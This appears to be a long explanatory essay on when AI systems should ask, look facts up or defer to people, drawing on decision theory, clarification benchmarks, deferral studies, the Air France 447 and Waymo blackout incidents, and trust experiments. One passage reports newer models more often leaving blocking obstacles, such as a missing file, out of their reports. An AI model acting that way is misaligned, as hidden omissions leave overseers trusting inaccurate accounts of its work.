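The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out if they learn a missing fact first. Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Let C(a, Y) be the cost of taking action a when the outcome is Y, o the recorded data and U the missing value. Then

value = minₐ E[C(a, Y) | o] − E[ minₐ E[C(a, Y) | o, U] | o ]

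The first term is the expected loss from the best action chosen without knowing the missing value. The second is the average loss if the decision-maker learns the value before choosing the best action.

For the sepsis patient with no lactate result, a normal lactate would mean a 5% risk of sepsis and a high one a 50% risk. Suppose untreated sepsis causes 100 points of harm, and treatment causes 20 and always works. Treatment is then worthwhile when the risk is above 20%, which is the threshold the hospital used.

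| What the doctor knows | Expected cost without treatment | Cost with treatment | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lactate result | 18.5 | 20 | 18.5 |
| Normal result (probability 0.7) | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| High result (probability 0.3) | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Without the test, the doctor's lowest possible expected loss is 18.5 points. With it, the expected loss is 0.7 · 5 + 0.3 · 20 = 9.5. The test is therefore worth up to 9 points, all from the 30% of cases in which a high result would change the decision and reduce the loss by 30 points.

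This figure holds only if the result arrives at once. Of all patients with this record, 15% have both a high lactate and sepsis. If waiting for the result did 60 points of harm to each of them, the average harm across all patients with this record would be 0.15 · 60 = 9 points, which would cancel the whole benefit.

Missing information is not worth asking for if it would not change the decision. If a high result meant a risk of only 15%, the doctor would not treat the patient whatever the test showed. The expected loss would be 8 points with or without the test, so the test would be worth nothing, even though the estimated risk would be three times as high after a high result as after a normal one.

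A gap can also matter, but too little to justify filling it. If the chance of a high result were 3% instead of 30%, the test would be worth 0.03 · 30 = 0.9 points. Ordering it would not be worthwhile if that deducted 2 points, but would be if it deducted half a point. The flagging rule described earlier, with its 5% tolerance, would not flag the gap in either case because it depends only on how likely the decision is to change.

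### Choosing the next measurement

When several values are missing, a system has to decide which to obtain first, a problem researchers call active feature acquisition. In the simplest version, the system calculates the benefit of each available measurement, subtracts its cost and requests the one with the largest difference. It then updates its estimates and repeats the process until no measurement is worth its cost. Two patients who start with the same missing values can therefore end up having different tests.

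A system that looks only one step ahead can stop requesting tests too early. Suppose two blood markers are each positive in half of patients, independently. The risk of sepsis is 25% if both are positive and 5% otherwise, which averages 10%. A positive result on one marker raises the risk only to 15%, still below the treatment threshold, so neither test alone would change the decision, and each has no value on its own. But a doctor who has both results will treat the quarter of patients with two positives and save 5 points on each, so the pair is worth 1.25 points per patient. A system that plans two steps ahead would order one test and request the other only if the first came back positive. That takes 1.5 tests per patient on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each test is less than about 0.83 points.

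Such a policy is hard to learn from hospital records, because they contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered. If the system requests a lactate test for a patient who never had one, developers have no result to show whether the request was right. They can estimate the missing result from similar patients, but as with the flagging rule, the estimate will be wrong if doctors had unrecorded reasons for skipping the test.

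### Whether language models pick the right question

A language model can ask for almost anything, so it has no fixed list of tests to compare. The answer to a good question helps distinguish between the remaining possibilities. If eight possibilities are equally likely, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while one that checks a single possibility removes only 0.54 bits on average.

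*QuestBench* (2025) tests whether models can find such a question. Each problem lacks one fact, and the model has to pick from a list the question whose answer would make the problem solvable. The model therefore only has to identify the gap, not notice that there is one. The four sets of problems cover logical deduction, planning how to rearrange blocks when part of the starting arrangement is hidden, school maths in words, and school maths written as equations. The table shows how often four models chose correctly when the prompt gave no examples and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

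| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths as equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% | 96.7% |

A school maths problem has few quantities, so a model can work backwards from the quantity it needs until it finds one without a value. In logic and planning, it may have to search through many chains of rules, which is probably why the scores are so much lower. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score to 34.0% but lowered its score on equations to 74.2%. It lowered GPT-4o's planning score to 16.4%.

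These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models would probably do much better. The results are still useful because the same model could be nearly perfect at finding the missing fact in one kind of problem and poor at it in another.

### How CLAIM learns when to ask and what to ask

Everyday requests such as "recommend some coffee shops" have no single missing variable. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models to detect that such a request is incomplete. Five different language models answer the request, and software calculates the semantic entropy across their answers instead of across repeated answers from one model.

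The software marks a request as needing clarification if the entropy is at least 0.45. With answers from five models, one answer that differs from the other four is enough, because the entropy is then 0.72 bits, or 0.50 using natural logarithms.

Disagreement between models can be a misleading sign of whether a request lacks information. Five models may disagree about an obscure fact that the user cannot supply, or agree because they all make the same unstated assumption. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model read the request and judge whether it lacks essential information. If this judgement conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides.

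To choose what to ask, a language model writes three questions about different aspects of the request and invents a user's reply to each. The five models then answer the request again with each reply added. If E₁ is the entropy before a question and E₂ the entropy after the reply, the information gain is

IG = E₁ − E₂

Suppose five models each give a different dose when the owner has not mentioned the dog's weight. The entropy of their answers is 2.32 bits. If adding the weight makes all five give the same dose, the gain is the full 2.32 bits. If adding only that the dog is a Labrador makes two give 125 mg and three give 150 mg, the entropy falls to 0.97 bits, a gain of 1.35 bits. The software keeps the question with the highest gain.

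Running all these models for every request would be slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues instead ran them in advance to produce about 10,000 examples, then used these to train one model with 8 billion parameters to answer or ask directly. The table compares this model with one of the same size without this training, and with ClariLM, an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples. "Decision" is how often the model was right about whether to ask. "Topic" is how often another language model judged that its question was about the right missing information.

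| Test | Measure | Qwen3-8B, untrained | ClariLM | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's own test | Decision | 55.7% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| ClariLM's own test | Topic | 21.2% | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| IN3 | Decision | 82.9% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
| IN3 | Topic | 31.6% | 66.3% | 63.2% |
| CLAMBER | Decision | 53.1% | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| CLAMBER | Topic | 28.5% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

CLAIM performs about as well as ClariLM with a twelfth as many training examples. It scored slightly higher on two tests and lower on IN3. The high IN3 scores for deciding whether to ask are less impressive than they look, because the published percentages are consistent with a test of 108 requests, 95 of them vague. A model that always asked would be right 88% of the time on such a test. On CLAMBER, CLAIM was wrong about whether to ask in more than a third of cases.

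Selecting training questions by information gain helped the model choose what to ask more than it helped it decide whether to ask. When Yang and colleagues trained a version without this selection, its decisions about whether to ask were only somewhat worse, but the share of its questions on the right topic fell from 55% to 43% on ClariLM's test, from 72% to 51% on IN3 and from 62% to 45% on CLAMBER. Both versions lacked the final stage of reinforcement learning, which improved most of the scores but lowered the topic score on IN3.

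Information gain measures how much a reply reduces disagreement, whatever the disagreement is about, so it is different from the value of information. Learning which of two equally good cafés a user prefers can remove as much entropy as learning which of two doses is fatal. For a drug question, a system would have to weight the possible answers by the harm that could result from confusing them.

### Looking the fact up

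A dog owner who asks about a drug that came on the market last month has no information to add, so a clarifying question would only waste time. The model can search a current drug reference instead. If the dog's weight is in the clinic's records, a system with access to them doesn't need to ask for it. It makes sense to search first and ask only about what the user alone knows, such as which symptoms the dog has today or what the user wants.

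A search takes little effort, but it does not always find the missing information. A model may find an outdated page or one about a similarly named drug. It can also find plenty of relevant text that does not answer the question. Su and Cardie's models asked for clarification even less often when given Wikipedia passages. The system therefore has to check again after the search whether it has what it needs.

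### Agents that work for hours

A chatbot that guesses wrong gives one bad answer, which the user may correct in the next message, but an agent that works alone for hours builds on its guesses. Suppose an agent is doing an eight-hour rewrite of a clinic's software. After an hour, it finds a table of weights with no unit and estimates an 80% chance that they are in kilograms and a 20% chance that they are in pounds. If it guesses wrong, somebody will have to redo the remaining seven hours of work, so guessing kilograms has an expected loss of 1.4 hours. If the agent stops to ask and the user takes an hour to reply, it loses one hour, so asking is slightly better. At 90% confidence, the expected loss from guessing falls to 0.7 hours, and guessing is better.

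That calculation holds only if somebody finds the mistake at the end. If nobody does, the software will treat pounds as kilograms and print doses 2.2 times too high. Each further assumption also makes an error more likely. An agent that makes ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being right, has only a 60% chance of getting them all right.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, gave coding agents real bug reports from open-source projects with much of the detail removed. In one condition the agents had only the shortened report, and in another they could question a simulated user who had the full one. Asking questions improved their success rate by up to 74% in relative terms. But the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so they could not be relied on to ask when they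 needed to. The simulated user replied immediately and never got annoyed, so the study shows how much the answers helped but doesn't measure how much the questions would disrupt a real user.

An agent can reduce the delay caused by asking if it continues with other parts of the job while it waits. OpenAI says in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the result. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company says the model can keep working on whatever does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on consequential decisions. This closely follows the logic of the value of information, but the announcement gives no figures for how often the model chooses correctly. Li, Cao and colleagues' test of web agents, which included GPT-6 Astra, gives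 some reason for caution because most of the agents' questions were not about missing requirements.

An agent that cannot ask can still list its assumptions and the obstacles it met. If it reports that it assumed the weights were in kilograms, the user can check one dog's record in a minute. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card calls these "known obstacles".

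An agent can detect that a file is missing and still fail to report it. Suppose a manager asks for a total from three regional spreadsheets and one of them is missing. An agent that adds up the other two, or uses last year's figures for the missing region, produces a plausible total. The manager has no reason to doubt it unless the agent mentions the missing spreadsheet.

OpenAI says that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce how often the models leave obstacles out of their reports. That suggests the models can report obstacles but that their training did not make them do so consistently enough. Businesses that use the same models in their own software without similar instructions may not see the improvement. The finding covers two tests, so it does not establish how often the models leave out obstacles in ordinary work.

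### Deferring to whoever is better at the case

A system can also hand over the whole decision, which researchers call deferral. The obvious rule is to defer whenever the system's confidence is low, but this ignores how well the person would do. Let a be the probability that the system gets a case right and h the probability that the person does. If c is again the penalty for a wrong answer and the person's time costs d points, deferring is better when

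(h − a) · (1 + c) > d

Suppose someone has to choose a dose for every animal, c is 9, and calling a vet takes half a point off the score for each case. Calling the vet is then worthwhile only if the vet is more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the software. The table compares this rule with one that defers to the vet whenever the software's confidence is below 90%.

| Case | Software right | Vet right | Confidence rule | Better choice |
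|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine record | 98% | 96% | Software | Software |
| No weight recorded | 40% | 98% | Vet | Vet |
| Rare combination of drugs | 80% | 60% | Vet | Software |
| Very young puppy | 92% | 99% | Software | Vet |

The vet does well on the record without a weight because they can weigh the dog, but badly on the rare combination of drugs because, like the software, they have never seen it. The confidence rule gets the last two cases wrong even though the software's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

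In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier with an extra output that means "defer". The training data include an expert's decision on each case as well as the right answer, so the classifier can learn where the expert tends to be better. Because it learns how particular people perform under particular conditions, its rule for deferring may be out of date if, for example, a veterinary clinic hires a new vet or its current vet has to handle twice as many cases.

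Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to medical images in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, takes the score that an existing AI gives an image. It uses past cases with known diagnoses to learn at which scores the AI was more accurate than clinicians. It then accepts the AI's result at those scores and defers to a clinician at the others. On breast-screening data from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two people read each image, while missing no more cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

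CoDoC's figures come from past cases that clinicians had already assessed, so they don't show how clinicians would perform if they received only the deferred cases and knew that the AI had deferred them. The next section covers how abstention affects people's later decisions.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a more cautious arrangement on new patients. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, aided by the AI's markings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between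 screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. An earlier report found that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The trial is good evidence that a score can direct people's attention to the cases that need it. It is weaker evidence for full deferral, where the AI decides some cases alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It also does not separate the benefit of allocating readers from the benefit of showing them the AI's markings.

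### Air France 447

Deferral assumes that the person can take over. The crew of Air France flight 447 had seconds to do so, much less time than the radiologists had to study each image. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigator, the aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

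The autopilot detected that its input was unreliable, stopped and alerted the crew, as many researchers want AI systems to do. But the pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. A standard procedure for this failure, holding a suitable pitch and engine thrust, could have kept the aircraft stable until the correct readings returned. The BEA found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to use that procedure there.

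Missing data then confused the crew a second time. The stall warning system rejected its measurements as invalid when the indicated airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. Silence could mean either that there was no stall or that the system had no valid measurements, and the crew had no simple way to tell which.

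The accident shows that a correct and clearly announced handover can fail if the person is unprepared. But the BEA reviewed more than a dozen similar incidents in which the crews kept control, so the accident does not show that such handovers usually fail. Nor does it show that the autopilot should have stayed on, because flying on false airspeed readings can also cause a stall. The autopilot was a conventional program with fixed rules, so the case is evidence about people taking over at short notice rather than about machine learning.

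### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused what Waymo called "a concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting in the road for a reply.

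Waymo's account doesn't say how many cars were sending requests at the same time. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company mostly repeated its earlier explanation at a regulator's conference in January and did not say how many cars had stalled. Some figures emerged at a city hearing on 2 March. Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered it between noon and 11 pm. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused stoppages with cars, since some cars stopped more than once.

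These figures don't include the number of simultaneous requests, which the averages suggest is important. Spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. If every crossing had required a one-minute check, 11 remote assistants could have handled them, and Waymo had about 70. So either the requests came in bursts, each check took much longer, or far fewer than 70 assistants were available. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car in its fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which may have delayed some replies.

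A queue can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. If 70 assistants each handle one request a minute and 80 requests arrive each minute, the number of waiting cars grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than eight minutes to reach an assistant, although each check is as easy as before.

According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them was on hold for 53 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

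A rule that makes sense for one car can therefore fail for a fleet. On an ordinary day, a confirmation takes a few seconds, so it is worth requesting even if it rarely changes what the car does. During the outage, hundreds of cars were in the same unusual situation. Each confirmation was as useful as before, but requesting it caused much more delay because it lengthened the wait for the other cars. A system that decides case by case whether to ask will leave out this added delay unless it also factors in the queue.

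What a car does while it waits matters too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state from one that only pauses. A car that pulls over before asking can wait ten minutes without blocking an ambulance.

Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars ask for help. In a regional outage it can now send information to the whole fleet, and Wang quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The 7,000 successful crossings give this some support, but Waymo has not said how many involved a confirmation or how often an assistant told a car not to go. Dropping the check loses little if assistants almost always agreed with the cars, but if they often stopped a car from pulling out in front of traffic, the cars will have to make that judgement themselves.

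## Whether operators' trust depends on a system knowing its limits

A system's request for help or "I don't know" improves a decision only if the operator responds sensibly. DARPA claims that machines unaware of their own competence reduce trust. That claim is partly about how people respond, so researchers can test it in experiments. The results are mixed, partly because "trust" can refer to how someone feels about a system, how they use it or whether it deserves their confidence.

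### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A vet who expects dosing software to print a safe dose trusts it. Reliance is behaviour, in this case giving the printed dose. The two usually go together, but a vet with a full waiting room may give a dose they doubt. Another may trust the software but work out the dose by hand because opening the program takes too long.

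Trustworthiness is a property of the system, regardless of what people believe about it. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, explain that trust is warranted to the extent that people's beliefs about the system's trustworthiness are accurate. People can base these beliefs on how well the system performs, how it works or what its designers built it to do. According to Lucas and colleagues, people often assume at first that a machine is perfect, and their trust drops quickly once they see it make an error.

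Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, a usage that dates from a 1987 paper by Muir. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

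Calibrated trust can still be too coarse. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether trust is tied to particular functions of a system. Suppose a vet has 92% confidence in every dose from software whose average accuracy is 92.2%. The vet's trust is well calibrated overall but has no resolution, because it stays the same even though the software is right on 98% of routine records and only 40% of hard ones.

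People rely on a system appropriately when they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They point to recent evidence that whether people rely on a system appropriately cannot be judged from their trust ratings. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is 95% accurate will usually be right but will catch none of its errors.

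### Whether operators can spot errors unaided

According to the argument for self-assessment, operators cannot have warranted trust in a system that does not assess its own limits. The argument assumes that every system encounters cases beyond its competence, which is true of most systems that serve the public but not of all systems.

The next assumption in the argument is that operators cannot pick out these cases unaided. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and describes each piece to an AI model. The model chooses one of 24 similar-looking pieces, places it and reports what it did. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece and said what they would do next.

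Participants who saw only the AI's ordinary messages accepted 79% of its right moves and 78% of its wrong ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Another group, which read the same messages and also saw the AI's board, accepted only 30% of the wrong moves, though also fewer of the right ones (65%).

Operators can also use what they already know to judge an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people to rate answers to general questions about subjects such as health and law. Half of the answers were false. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than the false ones, so they could partly tell them apart without any warning. A vet would probably notice that 100 mg is too much for a small terrier, but might miss a dose that is 20% too high.

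Whether operators can spot errors therefore depends on the task and on what the interface shows them. Giving them a better view of what the system did can help as much as having the system assess itself.

### Two equally accurate systems

The next premise is that without a signal, operators must either check every answer or accept every answer. A thought experiment shows what a signal could add. Two systems each answer 100 cases and get 90 right. The first gives only its answers, while the second also flags 20 answers as doubtful, including 9 of its 10 errors. The operator has time to check 20 answers, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

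| | System without flags | System with flags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 20 checks | 2 on average | 9 |
| Errors left | 8 on average | 1 |
| Accuracy of the unchecked answers | 90% | 98.75% |

The premise is too strong, because the operator of the first system can check a random sample. But random checks are inefficient. The operator would have to check 90 answers to find 9 errors on average.

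It is less obvious that the second system deserves more trust. An operator with well-calibrated trust would have 98.75% confidence in its unflagged answers and 55% in its flagged ones. The average is

0.8 · 98.75% + 0.2 · 55% = 90%

which is the same as for the first system. The flags therefore justify trust with a higher resolution, but not a higher average level of trust in the answers.

However, Lee and See define trust by whether a system will help people achieve their goals, and the operator's goals are better met when one error remains than when eight do. By that definition, the second system deserves more trust if the operator can act on the flags. If the operator has to use all 100 answers without checking any, both systems leave 10 errors.

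An operator could be justified in trusting a third system that never assesses itself but gets 99 of the 100 cases right, because higher accuracy could again make up for the lack of flags.

### Track records, published limits and other substitutes

Even when a system's accuracy is not high enough, the operator may be able to judge it from other information, most obviously its track record. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, an agent could answer for its team before anyone had seen its answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The players could mute an agent for the rest of a game.

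Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted its agent. Eight of the nine teams earned more points on average than they would have by leaving their agents active, and they captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment, when the agent might already have lost the team points. In one game, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. The team immediately asked to mute the agent.

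Learning from a track record is slower when errors are rare. A system with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 cases, so its operator may not know what its errors look like. A track record is also a poor guide when the cases change. The trivia teams could respond to a run of bad answers, but a clinic that has only treated dogs has no record of how its software handles foxes.

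Published operating limits can cover cases the operator has never seen. If a manual limits the software to dogs, a receptionist who sees a fox on the table has enough information to call a vet. This works if the developer knew about the limit and the operator can recognise when it applies. A driver can easily follow a rule against using an assistance system in snow, but not one against using it when a camera is slightly out of alignment.

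A published average of a system's reliability is less informative than a list of conditions. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence updated continually during the flight.

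The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Because the participants were professionals doing a realistic task, this is good evidence that a signal that varies from case to case helps. It does not show that the updated display would work better than a clear list of the conditions in which the aid fails.

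The operator's own knowledge is another substitute, as the puzzle participants showed when they could see the board. The last substitute is a separate monitor, such as a second program that checks the first one's inputs or answers. A reliable warning is equally useful to the operator whichever program produces it. A monitor can also use different information from the main system, so it may catch errors that the main system makes with high confidence.

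### The HRL Laboratories experiment

The argument also requires a system to be able to give a signal that tracks its errors, and the quality of such signals varies widely. In the trivia tournaments, when an agent disagreed with its human teammates, using the agent's stated confidence to choose between the two answers did little better than chance. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

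A signal can work well on a simpler task. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested one at HRL Laboratories. They paired people with two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate but measured their confidence differently. The "unaware" classifier used the probability of its chosen label. The "aware" classifier used a second neural network trained to output 1 when the label was right and 0 when it was wrong.

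Each participant worked through 50 photographs of objects such as ships, dogs and aeroplanes with one classifier and 50 with the other. For each photograph, the classifier signalled whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over and type a label. The participant then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their overall trust in the classifier.

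Each of the two rounds had eight participants. In the first, a classifier sent a help request when its confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by five percentage points whenever the participant ignored a request and rose by five whenever they intervened without one. Participants reported about 34% higher trust in the aware classifier. The table gives this round's other results as averages per 50 photographs.

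| | Unaware classifier | Aware classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors that participants let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times participants took over unnecessarily | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy of the team | 90% | 95% |

In the second round, the researchers replaced the threshold with a neural network that predicted whether the participant would help, based on the classifier's confidence and an estimate of the participant's trust. Participants trusted the aware classifier about 52% more than the unaware one. Over-reliance and under-reliance also fell significantly, and team performance improved significantly.

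The effects were large and appeared in both rounds, and each participant used both classifiers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the 16 participants were all engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories who had worked with AI before. The experiment therefore gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effects, and they may differ for other people.

Participants may have trusted the aware classifier more partly because they scored more points with it, and their running score was on the screen throughout. A team received 100 points for each photograph, but 0 if the participant let an error through or took over when the classifier would have been right. Based on the figures in the table, the average score was about 87 with the aware classifier and 72 with the unaware one.

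The scoring also made the system's self-assessment valuable by design. The researchers had chosen clear photographs of single objects, which most people could label without help, so participants could have labelled every photograph themselves if there had been no penalty for unnecessary takeovers. The penalty is a reasonable substitute for the value of an operator's time, but an operator whose checks are quick and easy would gain less from the system's self-assessment.

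The second network uses features from the classifier to predict whether the classifier's label is right. The researchers call this self-assessment, but it could also be called a separate monitor. The experiment supports giving operators an accurate warning, but it does not show that the warning has to come from the system itself.

### Displayed confidence that did not raise trust

Warmsley and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier one that had a different result. Ingram and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating trust toward an autonomous image classifier*, tested whether people would trust a classifier more if they could see its confidence. According to Warmsley and colleagues, seeing the confidence did not increase trust, which depended largely on the classifier's accuracy.

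Warmsley and colleagues suggest this was because the earlier study displayed the probability of the chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. Their own results fit this explanation, since their unaware classifier used the same kind of score and earned less trust. But their classifiers also sent requests for help and adjusted how often they sent them, so the two experiments differ in more than the quality of the confidence score.

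Other studies of reliability displays have also had mixed results. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, gave ten experts in digital tools for construction two versions of a planning system. The experts adjusted their confidence and reliance to the reliability the system displayed. But Fröhlich and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a display made people more aware of an automated system without significantly affecting their trust. In another study, confidence cues did not help people detect objects by sonar. In a third, people using form-filling software made more errors when it displayed its reliability.

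### How people respond to hedges

An accurate signal is useful only if operators use it well, which is the argument's last premise. People respond to how confident an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how the answer was introduced. The table gives some of the results.

| Introduction to the answer | How often people relied on it |
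|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on an answer introduced only with "I would answer" as much as on one marked "fairly sure". Small differences in wording, such as between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", may also affect reliance, even though the two phrases mean much the same. If a model uses these phrases out of habit, operators will change their behaviour for no good reason. The hedges that models produce unprompted are weak signs of error.

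Poelitz and colleagues tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They added a precise description of the chosen piece to the AI's messages, then added hedges in two ways. In one condition, they used the right answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves. In the other, they added a hedge whenever the model's stated beliefs about which piece was meant were sufficiently uncertain. The last column below combines the two acceptance rates, assuming that 36% of moves are right, the model's accuracy on the study's puzzles.

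| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Message with a description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Ordinary message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

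Hedges on wrong moves helped a great deal, but no real system could target them this way because it would need to know the right answers. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made participants more suspicious of both right and wrong moves. On the moves in this study, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 for distinguishing right from wrong, so these hedges were no better than random warnings. Participants had no way to know this, and they thought the AI sounded about equally unsure in both conditions.

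The experiment is a limited guide to real use. Participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences. The recorded model was GPT-4.1, and a newer model might place its hedges better. Unnecessary suspicion would also have done more harm if most moves had been right. With the same acceptance rates and 90% of moves right, 59% of responses would have been appropriate with the model's own hedges and 75% with the description alone.

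Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people were less confident in an AI's answers, and less likely to accept them, when the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Later accounts differ on whether this was an improvement. Poelitz and colleagues write that people's accuracy did not increase, while the abstention researchers discussed below write that such phrases can reduce over-reliance. Both could be true if people rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones.

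A well-placed warning can also fail because the operator does no better than the system on the doubtful cases. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people shown the AI's confidence accepted its high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the earlier example of two systems, the flagged answers were 55% accurate, so an operator who could only replace them with guesses that were also 55% accurate would gain nothing from the flags.

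Agreement with an AI can also mislead people. The trivia teams answered some questions before seeing suggestions from two AI agents. When a team was wrong, one agent made the same error and the other agent was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

### How abstention affects later advice

When a system abstains, operators lose one piece of advice and may also treat its other advice differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

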